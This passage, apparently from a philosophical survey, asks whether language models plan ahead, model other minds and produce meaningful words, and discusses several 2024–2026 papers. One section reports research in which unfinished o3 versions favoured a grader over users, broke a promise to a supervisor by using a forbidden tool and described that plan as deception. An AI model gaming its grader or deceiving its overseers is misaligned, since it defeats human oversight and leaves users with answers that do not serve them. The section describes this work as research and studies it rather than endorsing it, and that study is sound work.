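These experiments show that a system that outputs one token at a time can take later tokens into account. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a state that formed before a line of verse determined the line's last word and influenced the words leading up to it. Opus 4 and 4.1 also used an earlier state to judge whether they had intended a word. Changing these states changes what the model writes, so they are not just interpretations of the transcript. This also distinguishes the models from Block's imaginary machine, which can only consult its list.

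However, no single experiment found all four features of Bob's aim in the same model on the same task, and the plans concerned only a noun, a rhyme or at most a topic. Bob's aim is for Alice to know something, and he could achieve it by saying "Burundi", pointing at a map or writing the name down. If she didn't hear him, he would try again. A representation of "accountant" that produces "an accountant" isn't an aim of that kind. To find such an aim, researchers would have to block one way of reaching a result and see whether the same internal state led the model to try another.

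Agents that work for hours do find other ways when something fails, which is behavioural evidence of such aims. Studies of planning inside networks haven't yet examined these agents. G. and Lindsey note that their models were well behind the best available and that they didn't test agents. Hanna and Ameisen give a reason to expect more planning in newer systems. During pretraining, writing "a" when "an" was needed has no further effect, because the training program supplies the correct word. When a model learns from the success or failure of its own output, its mistakes stay in the text and affect what follows, so it gains more from looking ahead.

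Even strong evidence that a system pursues results wouldn't show whether it was trying to tell anyone anything. The plans for "rabbit" and "accountant" were plans for text, and none of these experiments varied who was asking or what that person already knew. They therefore can't show whether the reader affected the plans.

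## Whether a model takes account of the person it addresses

Suppose Bob is alone, rehearsing for a geography quiz. He settles on "Burundi" before he says it, chooses the words that lead up to it and notices if he gets it wrong. He has an aim, but he isn't telling anyone anything. When he answers Alice, he wants her to believe something, and to believe it partly because she can see that he wants her to. An aim is communicative only if it is directed at a hearer's mind. A system with no idea that other people have beliefs could plan a sentence in detail and still not communicate.

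### Tiehen's causal argument

The philosopher Justin Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models are systems of this kind:

1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. Theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others believe, want and intend, is a causal theory. It includes such claims as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
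3. So language models have no theory of mind.
4. Performing a speech act, such as asserting or promising, requires intentions about the hearer's mental states, and therefore theory of mind.
5. So language models can't perform speech acts.

Tiehen takes no position on whether models have intentions. He could accept that Claude plans its rhymes and still deny that it can have intentions about what a reader thinks.

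He bases the first premise on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836. In the month after the local church prayed for rain, the chance of rain on any one day was 71% higher than at other times. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain this, because a long dry spell there tends to end in rain and also makes people pray.

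Suppose, for example, that half of all months are drought months, and that the church prays in 80% of these and in 10% of the others. Rain follows 30% of drought months and 15% of the others, whether or not anyone prays. Rain will then follow 28% of the months with prayers and 18% of those without. But if the church began to pray every month, rain would still follow 22.5% of all months, the same overall rate as before. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is 0.28 and P(rain | do(prayer)) is 0.225, where "do" marks an intervention.

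The first figure doesn't determine the second, since the same records would fit a world in which prayer caused rain. Pearl concludes that no system can learn causes from such data unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and Tiehen adds that standard language models start with none.

For the second premise, he relies on the theory-theory, the leading psychological account of theory of mind. He illustrates it with a tiny theory in which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn both words as names for the two links between damage and nail-biting, provided they already understood "causes".

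The remaining premise comes from Grice and Strawson. To assert that it is raining, a speaker must intend the hearer to believe it by recognising that intention, so the speaker must have some understanding of belief and intention. Tiehen imagines a "prayer parrot", a chatbot that a church in Murcia uses to answer prayer requests. It might produce "Please God, make it rain" at all the right moments, but he says it would have no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

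Tiehen acknowledges that someone could avoid this conclusion by arguing that we understand other minds by simulating them with our own, without a causal theory, or that asserting something only requires expressing a belief. He also allows that models might do something short of full assertion.

### Whether models can learn causes

Tiehen's description of the training data fits the Murcia records better than it fits text. A table of prayers and rainfall contains no causal claims, but people's writing is full of them, including reports of experiments and the economists' explanation of the Murcia records. Most people also learn from such claims that smoking causes cancer. A model that predicts people's writing well has to track which explanation the evidence supports. Tiehen could reply that the model learns only how the word "cause" combines with other words. But this is a different argument,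 since Pearl's result is about what data leave undetermined, and the training text includes causal explanations.

Post-training poses a more direct problem for the premise. When a model learns from the success or failure of its own output, the training program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Given the text so far, nothing else influences the draw, so no hidden common cause can explain why one choice earns more reward than another. This is in effect a randomised experiment. The procedure also credits the reward to the tokens the model produced, which is the kind of causal assumption Pearl requires. One therefore can't appeal to the data to rule out that the model ends up with a theory of causes. The training doesn't show that it has one, though, because an animal can learn that pressing a lever brings food without understanding why.

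Models' performance gives Tiehen some support. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) reports that models struggle with counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, and attributes this to their training on purely factual data. But the paper treats success on them as evidence that a model has internalised causal structure, "at least behaviorally". Tiehen needs the stronger claim that no amount of success would be enough.

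### Changing what someone believes

Tiehen's treatment of theory-of-mind tests has the same difficulty. He accepts that models do well on stories like the one about Sally's marble. People have to infer mental states they can't see, he explains, whereas words such as "believes" and "wants" appear in text, where a model can learn which words go with them. He argues that if models really understood minds, they would use that understanding constantly, to get help or information or to get their way. He says regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence than any quiz.

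Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, used a test that comes closer to this than a quiz does. They gave models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room. The models could move characters between rooms and move or alter objects, but couldn't persuade characters through conversation. To produce a false belief, a model had to get a character out of the room before changing something. Some goals concerned one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

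GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the 600 goals and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. However, the humans' results depended less on the story's setting, such as a hospital or a hotel. Every model did better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

Choosing actions for their effects on beliefs is an intervention in Pearl's sense, so this result counts against Tiehen's conclusion about theory of mind. It isn't decisive, because the characters follow simple rules, and a model could succeed with a rule such as "people believe what they last saw" without any richer idea of belief. The characters also didn't need to recognise what the model intended. The model was arranging evidence for them to find, like the man in Grice's example who leaves B's handkerchief near the murder scene.

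The evidence on conversation is more mixed. For *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The target does not know four of the nine facts. Two of these would win the target over to the persuader's proposal, but a persuader who reveals everything will lose, because a target who learns all four will choose a different proposal.

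When OpenAI's o3 could see what its target knew and valued, it did very well at persuading a bot programmed to respond only to relevant facts. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. But o3 persuaded human targets better than people did. Moore and colleagues conclude that it persuades through rhetoric and learned associations, without working out what a particular person thinks.

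This fits Tiehen's picture of a system that talks well about minds without investigating them. But o3 dates from 2025, and it failed specifically at discovering a hidden set of values over several turns. When given a description of the target's mental state, it could choose facts that would change the target's mind, which Moore and colleagues count as a limited capacity for planning with theory of mind. Telling somebody a fact rarely requires discovering hidden values. Alice asked, in effect, where Burundi was in relation to Rwanda, so Bob didn't have to question her to find out that she wanted to know.

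### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

Bob should also understand what he is doing when he makes a statement. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though it may well be true, since it often rains without our knowing. A speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, then denies believing it in the second. But someone who reads the first half aloud from a worksheet can sensibly add the second, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't present it as one's own belief.

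Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used this contrast to test whether language models take account of what a speaker is doing. They tested 12 models, mostly small open ones plus Claude Haiku 5.5, on 200 propositions such as "The side gate is closed". Each came in three versions, ending "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models had to say whether the speaker made sense. Overall, they accepted the harmless sentence most often and the contradiction least often, with Moore's sentence in between, as people do. Paraphrasing the endings made little difference.

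The next test kept the sentence but changed the situation. A teacher asks students to read out a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's line is "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't.

| Sentence | Change with reasoning | Change without reasoning |
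|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless sentence in the same classroom | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The two control sentences show that the classroom setting didn't make every sentence acceptable. The models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them, a distinction between speech acts that can't be determined from the words alone.

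### Robin as speaker and as listener's puzzle

Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reached these judgements. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats understanding as reasoning about why a speaker chose her words. It has three parts:

- A *literal listener* considers every situation in which the sentence is true.
- A *speaker* chooses among the things she may say, preferring those that narrow down the possibilities for the literal listener.
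- A *pragmatic listener* hears the sentence and works out which situations would lead such a speaker to say it.

In symbols, if A(s, u) is 1 when the speaker may say u in situation s and 0 when she may not, and N(u) is the number of situations in which u is true, then

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) ÷ N(u) and L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

S is the speaker's probability of saying u, L is the pragmatic listener's probability for the situation, and P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand. The simplest version of the framework has four situations:

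| Is the gate closed? | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What she is doing | Can she sensibly say Moore's sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It's closed | It's closed | Asserting | No |
| Yes | None | None | Asserting | No |
| Yes | It's closed | It's open | Asserting | Yes |
| No | It's open | It's open | Reading "closed" aloud | Yes |

In the last situation, Robin may say either "The gate is closed" or Moore's sentence. The first is true in three of the four situations and the second in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of .40 and .60.

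The third situation is less strange than it looks, because someone on a glass skywalk may have seen the inspection results and still be unable to believe that it's safe. She may say "It's safe, but I don't believe it is" if the rule for assertion lets speakers assert what their evidence supports. If the rule lets them assert only what they believe, she may not say this and should say that it isn't safe.

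Zheng and colleagues asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 situations. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in, given what she had said. When predicting her words, most of the models followed the belief rule, so they had her say on the skywalk that it isn't safe. But when inferring her situation, many accepted that she might be on the skywalk if she had uttered Moore's sentence, even though their own predictions had ruled out her saying it there. Such mismatches occurred in 2 to 34% of the relevant situations, depending on the model family, and in 27 to 58% when the models reasoned first.

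The models' written reasoning suggested a different method. When they saw the sentence without context, they rejected it in 70% of the reasoning traces by applying a known rule, often naming Moore's paradox. When the context made the sentence acceptable, they mostly reinterpreted it. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

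This is good evidence that the tested models recall a rule, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. It is weaker evidence about how they speak. Each model's "speaker" was its judgement of what Robin would say, so the mismatch is between two judgements about Robin. The study didn't test whether the models themselves avoid asserting what they don't believe. Bob has probably never thought about the rules of assertion, but he wouldn't tell Alice that it's Burundi and that he doesn't believe it is. The study also didn't ask people to make the same two sets of ratings, and their ratings might not match perfectly either.

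### Reading what a person means

Other experiments in 2026 tested whether models recognise what people mean but don't say. For example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and she replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo can infer that buying drinks would help. If Aya then adds that Cai must have done it by now, Bo should drop that inference. Linguists call the unstated message an *implicature* and say that Aya's addition *cancels* it.

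For *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 such cases, some invented and some from newspapers and recorded telephone conversations. A model passed a case if it rated the implied message more likely true than false, then gave it a lower probability after the cancellation. On the invented conversations, the best model passed 76% of cases and people passed 90%. On the recorded conversations, it passed 40% and people passed 72%.

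Some of the models' correct answers may also have depended little on the speaker. When someone says that some places do something, listeners usually infer that not all do. Two models got every case of this kind right without seeing what anyone had said. On the recorded conversations, GPT-5.4 kept the same judgement after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but passed only 32% of the cases where it had to revise its judgement.

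A model may also detect what someone wants and then not act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages in which people share something they have made. The two messages in each pair ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence showed whether the sender wanted the birdhouse admired or criticised.

In all six open models tested, a probe trained on the model's activations could identify which the sender wanted, even when the earlier sentence used wording new to the probe. A program that counted words did no better than guessing. When the sender only hinted, for instance by saying the thing was a birthday present for her mother or was going in her portfolio, the probe was still right 87 to 95% of the time. The wording in this version contained more clues, and the word-counting program was right 65% of the time.

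Three of the six models often offered criticism that nobody had asked for. The smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, respected a wish for admiration only 65% of the time. Kwon raised this to 98% by adding to the model's activations a pattern related to the sender's intent, so such information can affect a reply. But the change was crude, because in one Qwen model it also cut criticism that the sender had asked for from 77% of replies to 7%.

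Reading someone's intent is a different capacity from having an intent, so Kwon's probe doesn't show that a model intends anything towards the person with the birdhouse, nor does a poor score on implicatures rule it out. These studies do show that the network contains some of the information needed to address a particular person. Kwon found it in both pretrained models tested, neither of which had yet been trained as an assistant. Whether a reply is *for* that person depends on what the system uses the information to achieve.

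### The user and the grader

During post-training, a *grader*, usually an automated program, scores the model's replies. A model that has learned about the grader might choose its words to suit the grader instead of the user. Both motives normally lead to the same reply, because a good grader rewards what users want.

To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about each party. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbooks. One set described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. Another set reversed the preferences. They trained a copy of the same model on each set and compared the code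 that the two copies wrote:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't − rate when users like them and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might assume users like them too, and write them to please users.

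Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The models often did what the grader would reward instead of what users or developers wanted, and they did so more as training went on. How often they favored users over OpenAI's leadership changed much less. In one example, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

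They also tested honesty, this time with the grader and OpenAI's leadership favoring opposite behavior. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents.

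This is the kind of behaviour Tiehen said would impress him. In one transcript, the model planned to make the promise and break it, and its reasoning described this as "explicit deception". The researchers picked that transcript for its clarity, and the task required the model to make the promise, so the lie wasn't entirely the model's own idea. The model's use of the word "deception" also doesn't prove that it had the supervisor's beliefs in mind. But it is hard to describe a system as having no inkling of how others will respond to its text when it gives its word and breaks it depending on what it expects to be rewarded for.

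However, the same evidence makes it less clear that the model is addressing the user. A pupil who writes in an exam that Napoleon lost at Waterloo isn't trying to inform the examiner, who already knows, but he may still be communicating with her, since he wants her to recognise that he knows it. She can do so because she has a mind. A program that grades code by running tests has no mind, so a model that writes only to satisfy that program has an aim but isn't addressing anyone, including the user who reads the result.

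These findings don't show that ChatGPT answers Alice to satisfy a grader. The versions of o3 were unfinished, the tasks mostly involved code, and the "users" in the documents were programmers in general, not the person in the conversation. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to vary with the setting, and suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on what satisfies users, but reason about graders when working as an agent.

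Even a model that did care about its score might intend to inform Alice. If it tried to get her to understand where Burundi is because graders reward that, it would be like a salesman who truthfully tells a customer about a guarantee because he wants his commission. He has an ulterior motive, but he does mean to tell her. The model would not intend to inform Alice if it would have written the same words whether or not she could learn anything from them. She could still learn from them, just as someone who finds the pupil's exam paper on a bus could learn who lost at Waterloo.

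## Whether words can mean something without a speaker's intent

A language model that wrote only to satisfy a grader wouldn't be telling a user anything, but it might still produce the sentence "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda." In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that such a sentence is neither true nor false because it has no meaning, though most people would call it true. In their view, words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and language models can't have those intentions.

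Bender and Koller make speakers' intents part of their definition of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye instead use everyday examples to argue that even literal meaning depends on intent.

### Bats and boots

Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying animal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Sita has mistaken a cricket bat in the window for the animal, but everyone else can see what it is. Her listeners would naturally assume that she is talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said is false. If so, they argue, her intention to use the word for the animal determines what it means, rather than the most reasonable interpretation available to her listeners.

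They add that if Sita couldn't tell which kind of bat it was, it would be odd for her to say the sentence, even though she could be sure it was true in one sense or the other. She can leave the meaning to someone else only in special circumstances. For example, if she overhears the sentence and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window," the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported, even if she has no idea which kind of bat the speaker meant.

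Many sentences leave part of their meaning open in this way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

These examples wouldn't show that everything a model writes is meaningless, since many sentences contain no word like "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to other sentences with the example "There is something in the boot." In British English, the boot may be the storage space at the back of a car, but in Canadian English it is footwear. They argue that Sita's intention determines which kind of English she is speaking. More generally, any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible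 languages and mean something different in each. To use a sentence with its English meaning, a speaker needs some beliefs about what it means in English and how others will interpret it, and an intention to express something in particular.

On this account, intention alone isn't enough. If Sita is talking to Canadians in Toronto, she can't use "boot" to mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to realise what she means.

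Few speakers could describe any of this, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the attitudes to be *implicit*. Sita has one concept for each kind of bat, and each corresponds to one of the two words. This correspondence is her implicit belief about what the words mean. Her implicit intention is the connection between a thought and the words it leads her to say. If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she means the animal, whether or not she ever thinks about meaning. This intention is much simpler than the one Grice described, since Sita doesn't have to want anyone to recognise it. That simplicity also makes it harder to show that language models lack such intentions.

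### What a network does with "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a network encodes "bat" as the same *vector*, or list of numbers, whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment, so nothing in the network corresponds to Sita's two concepts. They also say that a model encodes a whole sentence the same way in every context.

This is true only of the vector the network starts with. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) contrasts the networks in today's chatbots with an earlier kind of language software, in which each word kept the same vector wherever it appeared, so "bank" had one vector for both rivers and finance. Today's networks also look up a fixed vector for each token, but they then adjust it repeatedly to fit the surrounding text. Each adjustment uses a weighted average of the vectors for the tokens in view,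 with the most weight on the tokens most relevant to the word.

A toy example with two-number vectors shows the effect. The first number represents a word's connection with animals and the second its connection with sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "innings" as (0, 2). To find how relevant one word is to another, we multiply their first numbers, multiply their second numbers and add the results. "Bat" scores 2 with itself and 2 with "cave", so the two words get equal weight and the new vector for "bat" is halfway between them, at (1.5, 0.5). If the earlier word is "innings" instead, "bat" becomes (0.5, 1.5). Real networks use far longer vectors, transform them in ways learned during training before comparing them, and repeat the process over many layers.

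Stone and Stojnić describe how training produces different activations for different senses of a word. To predict "serve" and "fault" near one use of "racket", and "din" and "banging" near another, the network must produce different activations for the two uses. They cite studies from 2019 and 2021 as strong evidence that models distinguish the senses of a word.

The mistake about vectors matters most in one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples. A user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They say there is no fact about what "bat" means here, and that we read it as the animal because that makes the reply relevant and informative. But the network has already processed "mammals" and "fly" before it writes "bat", so its activations will almost certainly differ from those in a reply about cricket. If different activations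 lead the network to write "bat" in the two cases, those activations play a role similar to that of Sita's two concepts.

Part of the argument still holds. A network that writes from left to right can use only earlier text, so if nothing before "A bat is stuck in the window" pointed to animals or sport, its activations at "bat" wouldn't favour the right meaning. Identical text up to that point also produces identical activations, whereas Sita could say the same words after the same conversation and mean either kind of bat.

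A network could tell two uses of a word apart without connecting each to the right thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its speakers had produced text with the same statistical patterns as ours, a network trained on that text would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. So nothing inside the network could make "bat" stand for bats rather than for whatever it stands for in English*.

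Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other points about mechanism are less convincing. They say that tokens often don't match units of meaning, so the network loses information about which units are meaningful. But speech doesn't arrive in separate words either. As Stone and Stojnić point out, the same stream of sound could be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", and listeners have to infer where the words are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a network can't know whether its numbers encode language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. But a neuron in Sita's brain can't know what its inputs stand for either, and Sita still understands English.

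They then compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who wants to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers where the F train goes and wants to help, while the model calculates which token is likely to come next. Like Shanahan's argument, this comparison leaves out how the network calculates the probabilities. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, the connection that Hanna and Ameisen found between "accountant" features and the words "an accountant" is at least part of an implicit intention. But nobody showed that the features belonged to a complete thought, such as that the F train goes to West 4th Street, or that they stood for accountants and not just for the word.

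They have a better argument based on randomness. Sita might word her answer in several ways, but all of them would give the same directions. Random draws can lead a model to give incompatible answers to the same question, as when ChatGPT gave Frankish two different places for Balzac's wedding. It is doubtful that a settled thought explains such answers. The argument doesn't apply when a model's answers differ only in wording.

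### Peano and the ants

One reply to the English* argument is that we shouldn't expect to find what a word stands for by looking inside a network, because we can't find it by looking inside people either. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) applies this *externalist* view of reference to language models.

Imagine that ants at a picnic happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. He is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but he has still made a claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants haven't made a claim about anyone.

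Luke's knowledge doesn't explain the difference. He had never heard of Peano until he read a short article that consisted of this one mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so if a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches may point at an elm and say, "This is a beech." His statement is false only because "beech" refers to beeches even when he uses it.

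A model that learned from the same article would have had as much contact with Peano as Luke did. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its training data consists of words with a history of use, not just shapes, and that this history can determine what the words stand for even if the model has no access to it. On this view, the English* argument shows only that meaning depends on more than the weights. Two identical networks could produce the same words with different meanings if the communities that wrote their training text used those words for different things.

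Mandelkern and Linzen call it a tricky question whether a model's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano in the right way to refer to him. They think it may, mainly because chatbots take part in conversation in seemingly ordinary ways.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Luke refers to Peano, but say that to do so he must at least implicitly intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who noted that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to take part in a linguistic community, and see no clear argument that models can't have it. But a general intention to speak English wouldn't determine which bat Sita meant.

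Common names raise a similar problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who also defend externalism about AI systems, suggest that a word used by a system can refer to the main source of the information the system associates with that word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to a famous boxer. The objection depends on the network having only one vector for the name. If the network adjusts the vector to fit the customer's details, it doesn't have to treat every Muhammad as the same person. Cappelen and Dever would still have to explain why the current conversation matters more than the training text in determining whom the name refers to.

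Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the conclusion for a narrow class of expressions, such as names, but doubt that it extends much further. The history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to an object that somebody once named. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and it's unclear where a language model is. "Us" and "them" often depend on whom the speaker has in mind. Baggio and Murphy also argue that words never refer to anything by themselves; people refer to things by using words. On their view, a model's sentences are true or false only relative to a reader's interpretation. They acknowledge that this is a problem, since we want to be able to say which parts of a machine-written biography of Peano are false.

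They are right about scope. A history of use may explain why "Burundi" in BOT's answer stands for Burundi, but it is less clear how that history would explain what "to the south of" means.

### Koch, Green and the invented name

In a 2025 exchange, Steffen Koch and Mitchell Green agreed that models' words can have their usual meanings but disagreed about why. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states like ours, so he needs a substitute for the intention Kripke required. In his account, that intention ensures that a speaker continues an existing practice of using a name instead of starting a new one, as the aardvark's owner does. People can do either, so their intention matters. Developers, however, build language models to use words as they are used in the training texts. In Koch's view, this design preserves what the names stand for without any intention.

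Wheeler, who explains the meaning of a chatbot's words by its designers' intentions, denies that its uses of names are connected to human chains of communication. Names that users introduce raise another problem for Koch. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has named her aardvark Napoleon and asks how often to feed him. If the chatbot replies that Napoleon needs feeding every evening, the reply is about the aardvark. But if the chatbot were designed only to continue the naming practices in its training texts, the reply would be about the emperor. Koch could say that the model also continues practices that begin in the conversation, but then its original training doesn't determine what a name stands for.

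Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, proposes a simpler explanation. He borrows J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, roughly the act of producing words as words of a language, in keeping with its grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" in a way that reflects which word is the noun and which the verb, without knowing any more Swahili. The sentence still means that the dog barks, so he may say something true without knowing what he has said. If dust settled into the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in producing the pattern. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. His explanation would cover words like "every" and "might" as well as names.

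Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that phatic acts themselves require an intention. An English speaker whose cough sounds just like "go" hasn't said the word. Koch also makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka". Even if somebody happens to have that name, a grammatical sentence in which Koch uses it isn't about that person, because nothing connects Koch to them.

The cough is a weaker objection than Koch thinks, because grammar played no part in producing it. By Green's test, it therefore isn't a phatic act, whatever the speaker intended. The invented name is a better objection, because it shows that a command of grammar isn't enough to connect a name with its bearer. Learning the name from people who already use it could supply the connection. If so, Green and Koch each explain part of why "Burundi" in a chatbot's reply is the ordinary English name: the model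 learned it from English texts and uses it in keeping with English grammar.

### Relying on a language that already exists

Grindrod thinks many philosophers have approached the question with theories of how thoughts and perceptions come to be about things, when they needed theories of how words do. Grindrod doubts that a network trained to predict text satisfies the theories about thought. But the question concerns words, and anyone who uses a word relies on a language that already exists. Speakers may have needed intentions to establish a convention, but that doesn't mean everyone who follows it needs them each time.

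He describes two theories under which models qualify. Gareth Evans held that a community associates a body of information with each name. *Producers* can add to this information because they deal directly with the thing named, while *consumers* rely on what producers pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On this view, language models use names properly, but only as consumers.

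Ruth Millikan's theory gives speakers' states of mind an even smaller role. She holds that people keep using a linguistic form because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. For example, people keep making statements partly because statements often produce true beliefs. A particular statement inherits that function from earlier statements, whatever the speaker has in mind and even if nobody believes it. The ants' trail inherits no such function, because the usefulness of the words did not affect how the ants moved. Grindrod argues that models reproduce words partly because of their functions, since by learning where words occur they pick up on the reasons people use them.

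He doesn't extend this to a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one, because he considers its analysis too shallow. A theory that bases meaning on ancestry can't easily justify that exclusion, since the simple program also repeats words that people kept using because they were useful. Either its output has meaning too, or a system's inner workings matter more than the theory suggests.

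Grindrod acknowledges a larger gap, since Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in one naming practice rather than another, mainly because different things can share a name. Grindrod mentions the proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. He says much more work is needed on words such as "that", because the usual alternatives to intention include pointing, tone of voice and what people can see, and models have little access to these. He suggests that communicative intentions may be one route to meaning, with models taking a different one.

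### Photocopies and Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald start from the view that models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written without expressing anything of their own. They argue that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing, beginning with very simple programs that predict words from short sequences and working up to modern models.

They compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, has meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copy has meaning only because the machine did not change Carson's text. If someone copied the book by hand and made enough mistakes, the meaning would be lost. A photograph of the ants' trail, they add, would mean no more than the trail.

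Lederman and Mahowald also argue that people can understand the text models produce, and that models produce it because it is understandable. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that almost any string is understandable under the conventions of some possible language. They think we give chatbots' sentences only *ersatz* meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. But this overlooks that the ants' trail would look the same if nobody had ever spoken English, whereas BOT writes English sentences because people wrote them before it.

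Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a case that is harder for the library view to explain. They asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe that person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be about Robespierre, but no earlier text used that name for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation is that GPT-4 has beliefs, desires and intentions. They offer the case as evidence to anyone with some confidence in interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's.

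Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend playing the same game. He wants to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the Revolution, but gets his history wrong and gives the description that fits Robespierre. They hold that his text is still about Robespierre, so the reference of a new name doesn't depend on the speaker's intention.

One could disagree and say that the friend has made false statements about Barras under a new name, just as Luke made a false statement about Peano. Unlike "Peano", the name "Marion Starlight" has no history to fix whom it refers to, and it isn't obvious that the description should count for more than the person the friend had in mind.

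Even if Stone and Stojnić are right about the name, we still have to explain why GPT-4 wrote details that together fit one man. An internal state that represented Robespierre and guided GPT-4's choice of details would explain it. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, such a state would come close to an implicit intention to write about him. But it would not amount to communicative intent, because GPT-4 could have picked out Robespierre without wanting any reader to recognise who Marion was.

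### Slips of the tongue and meaning as a low bar

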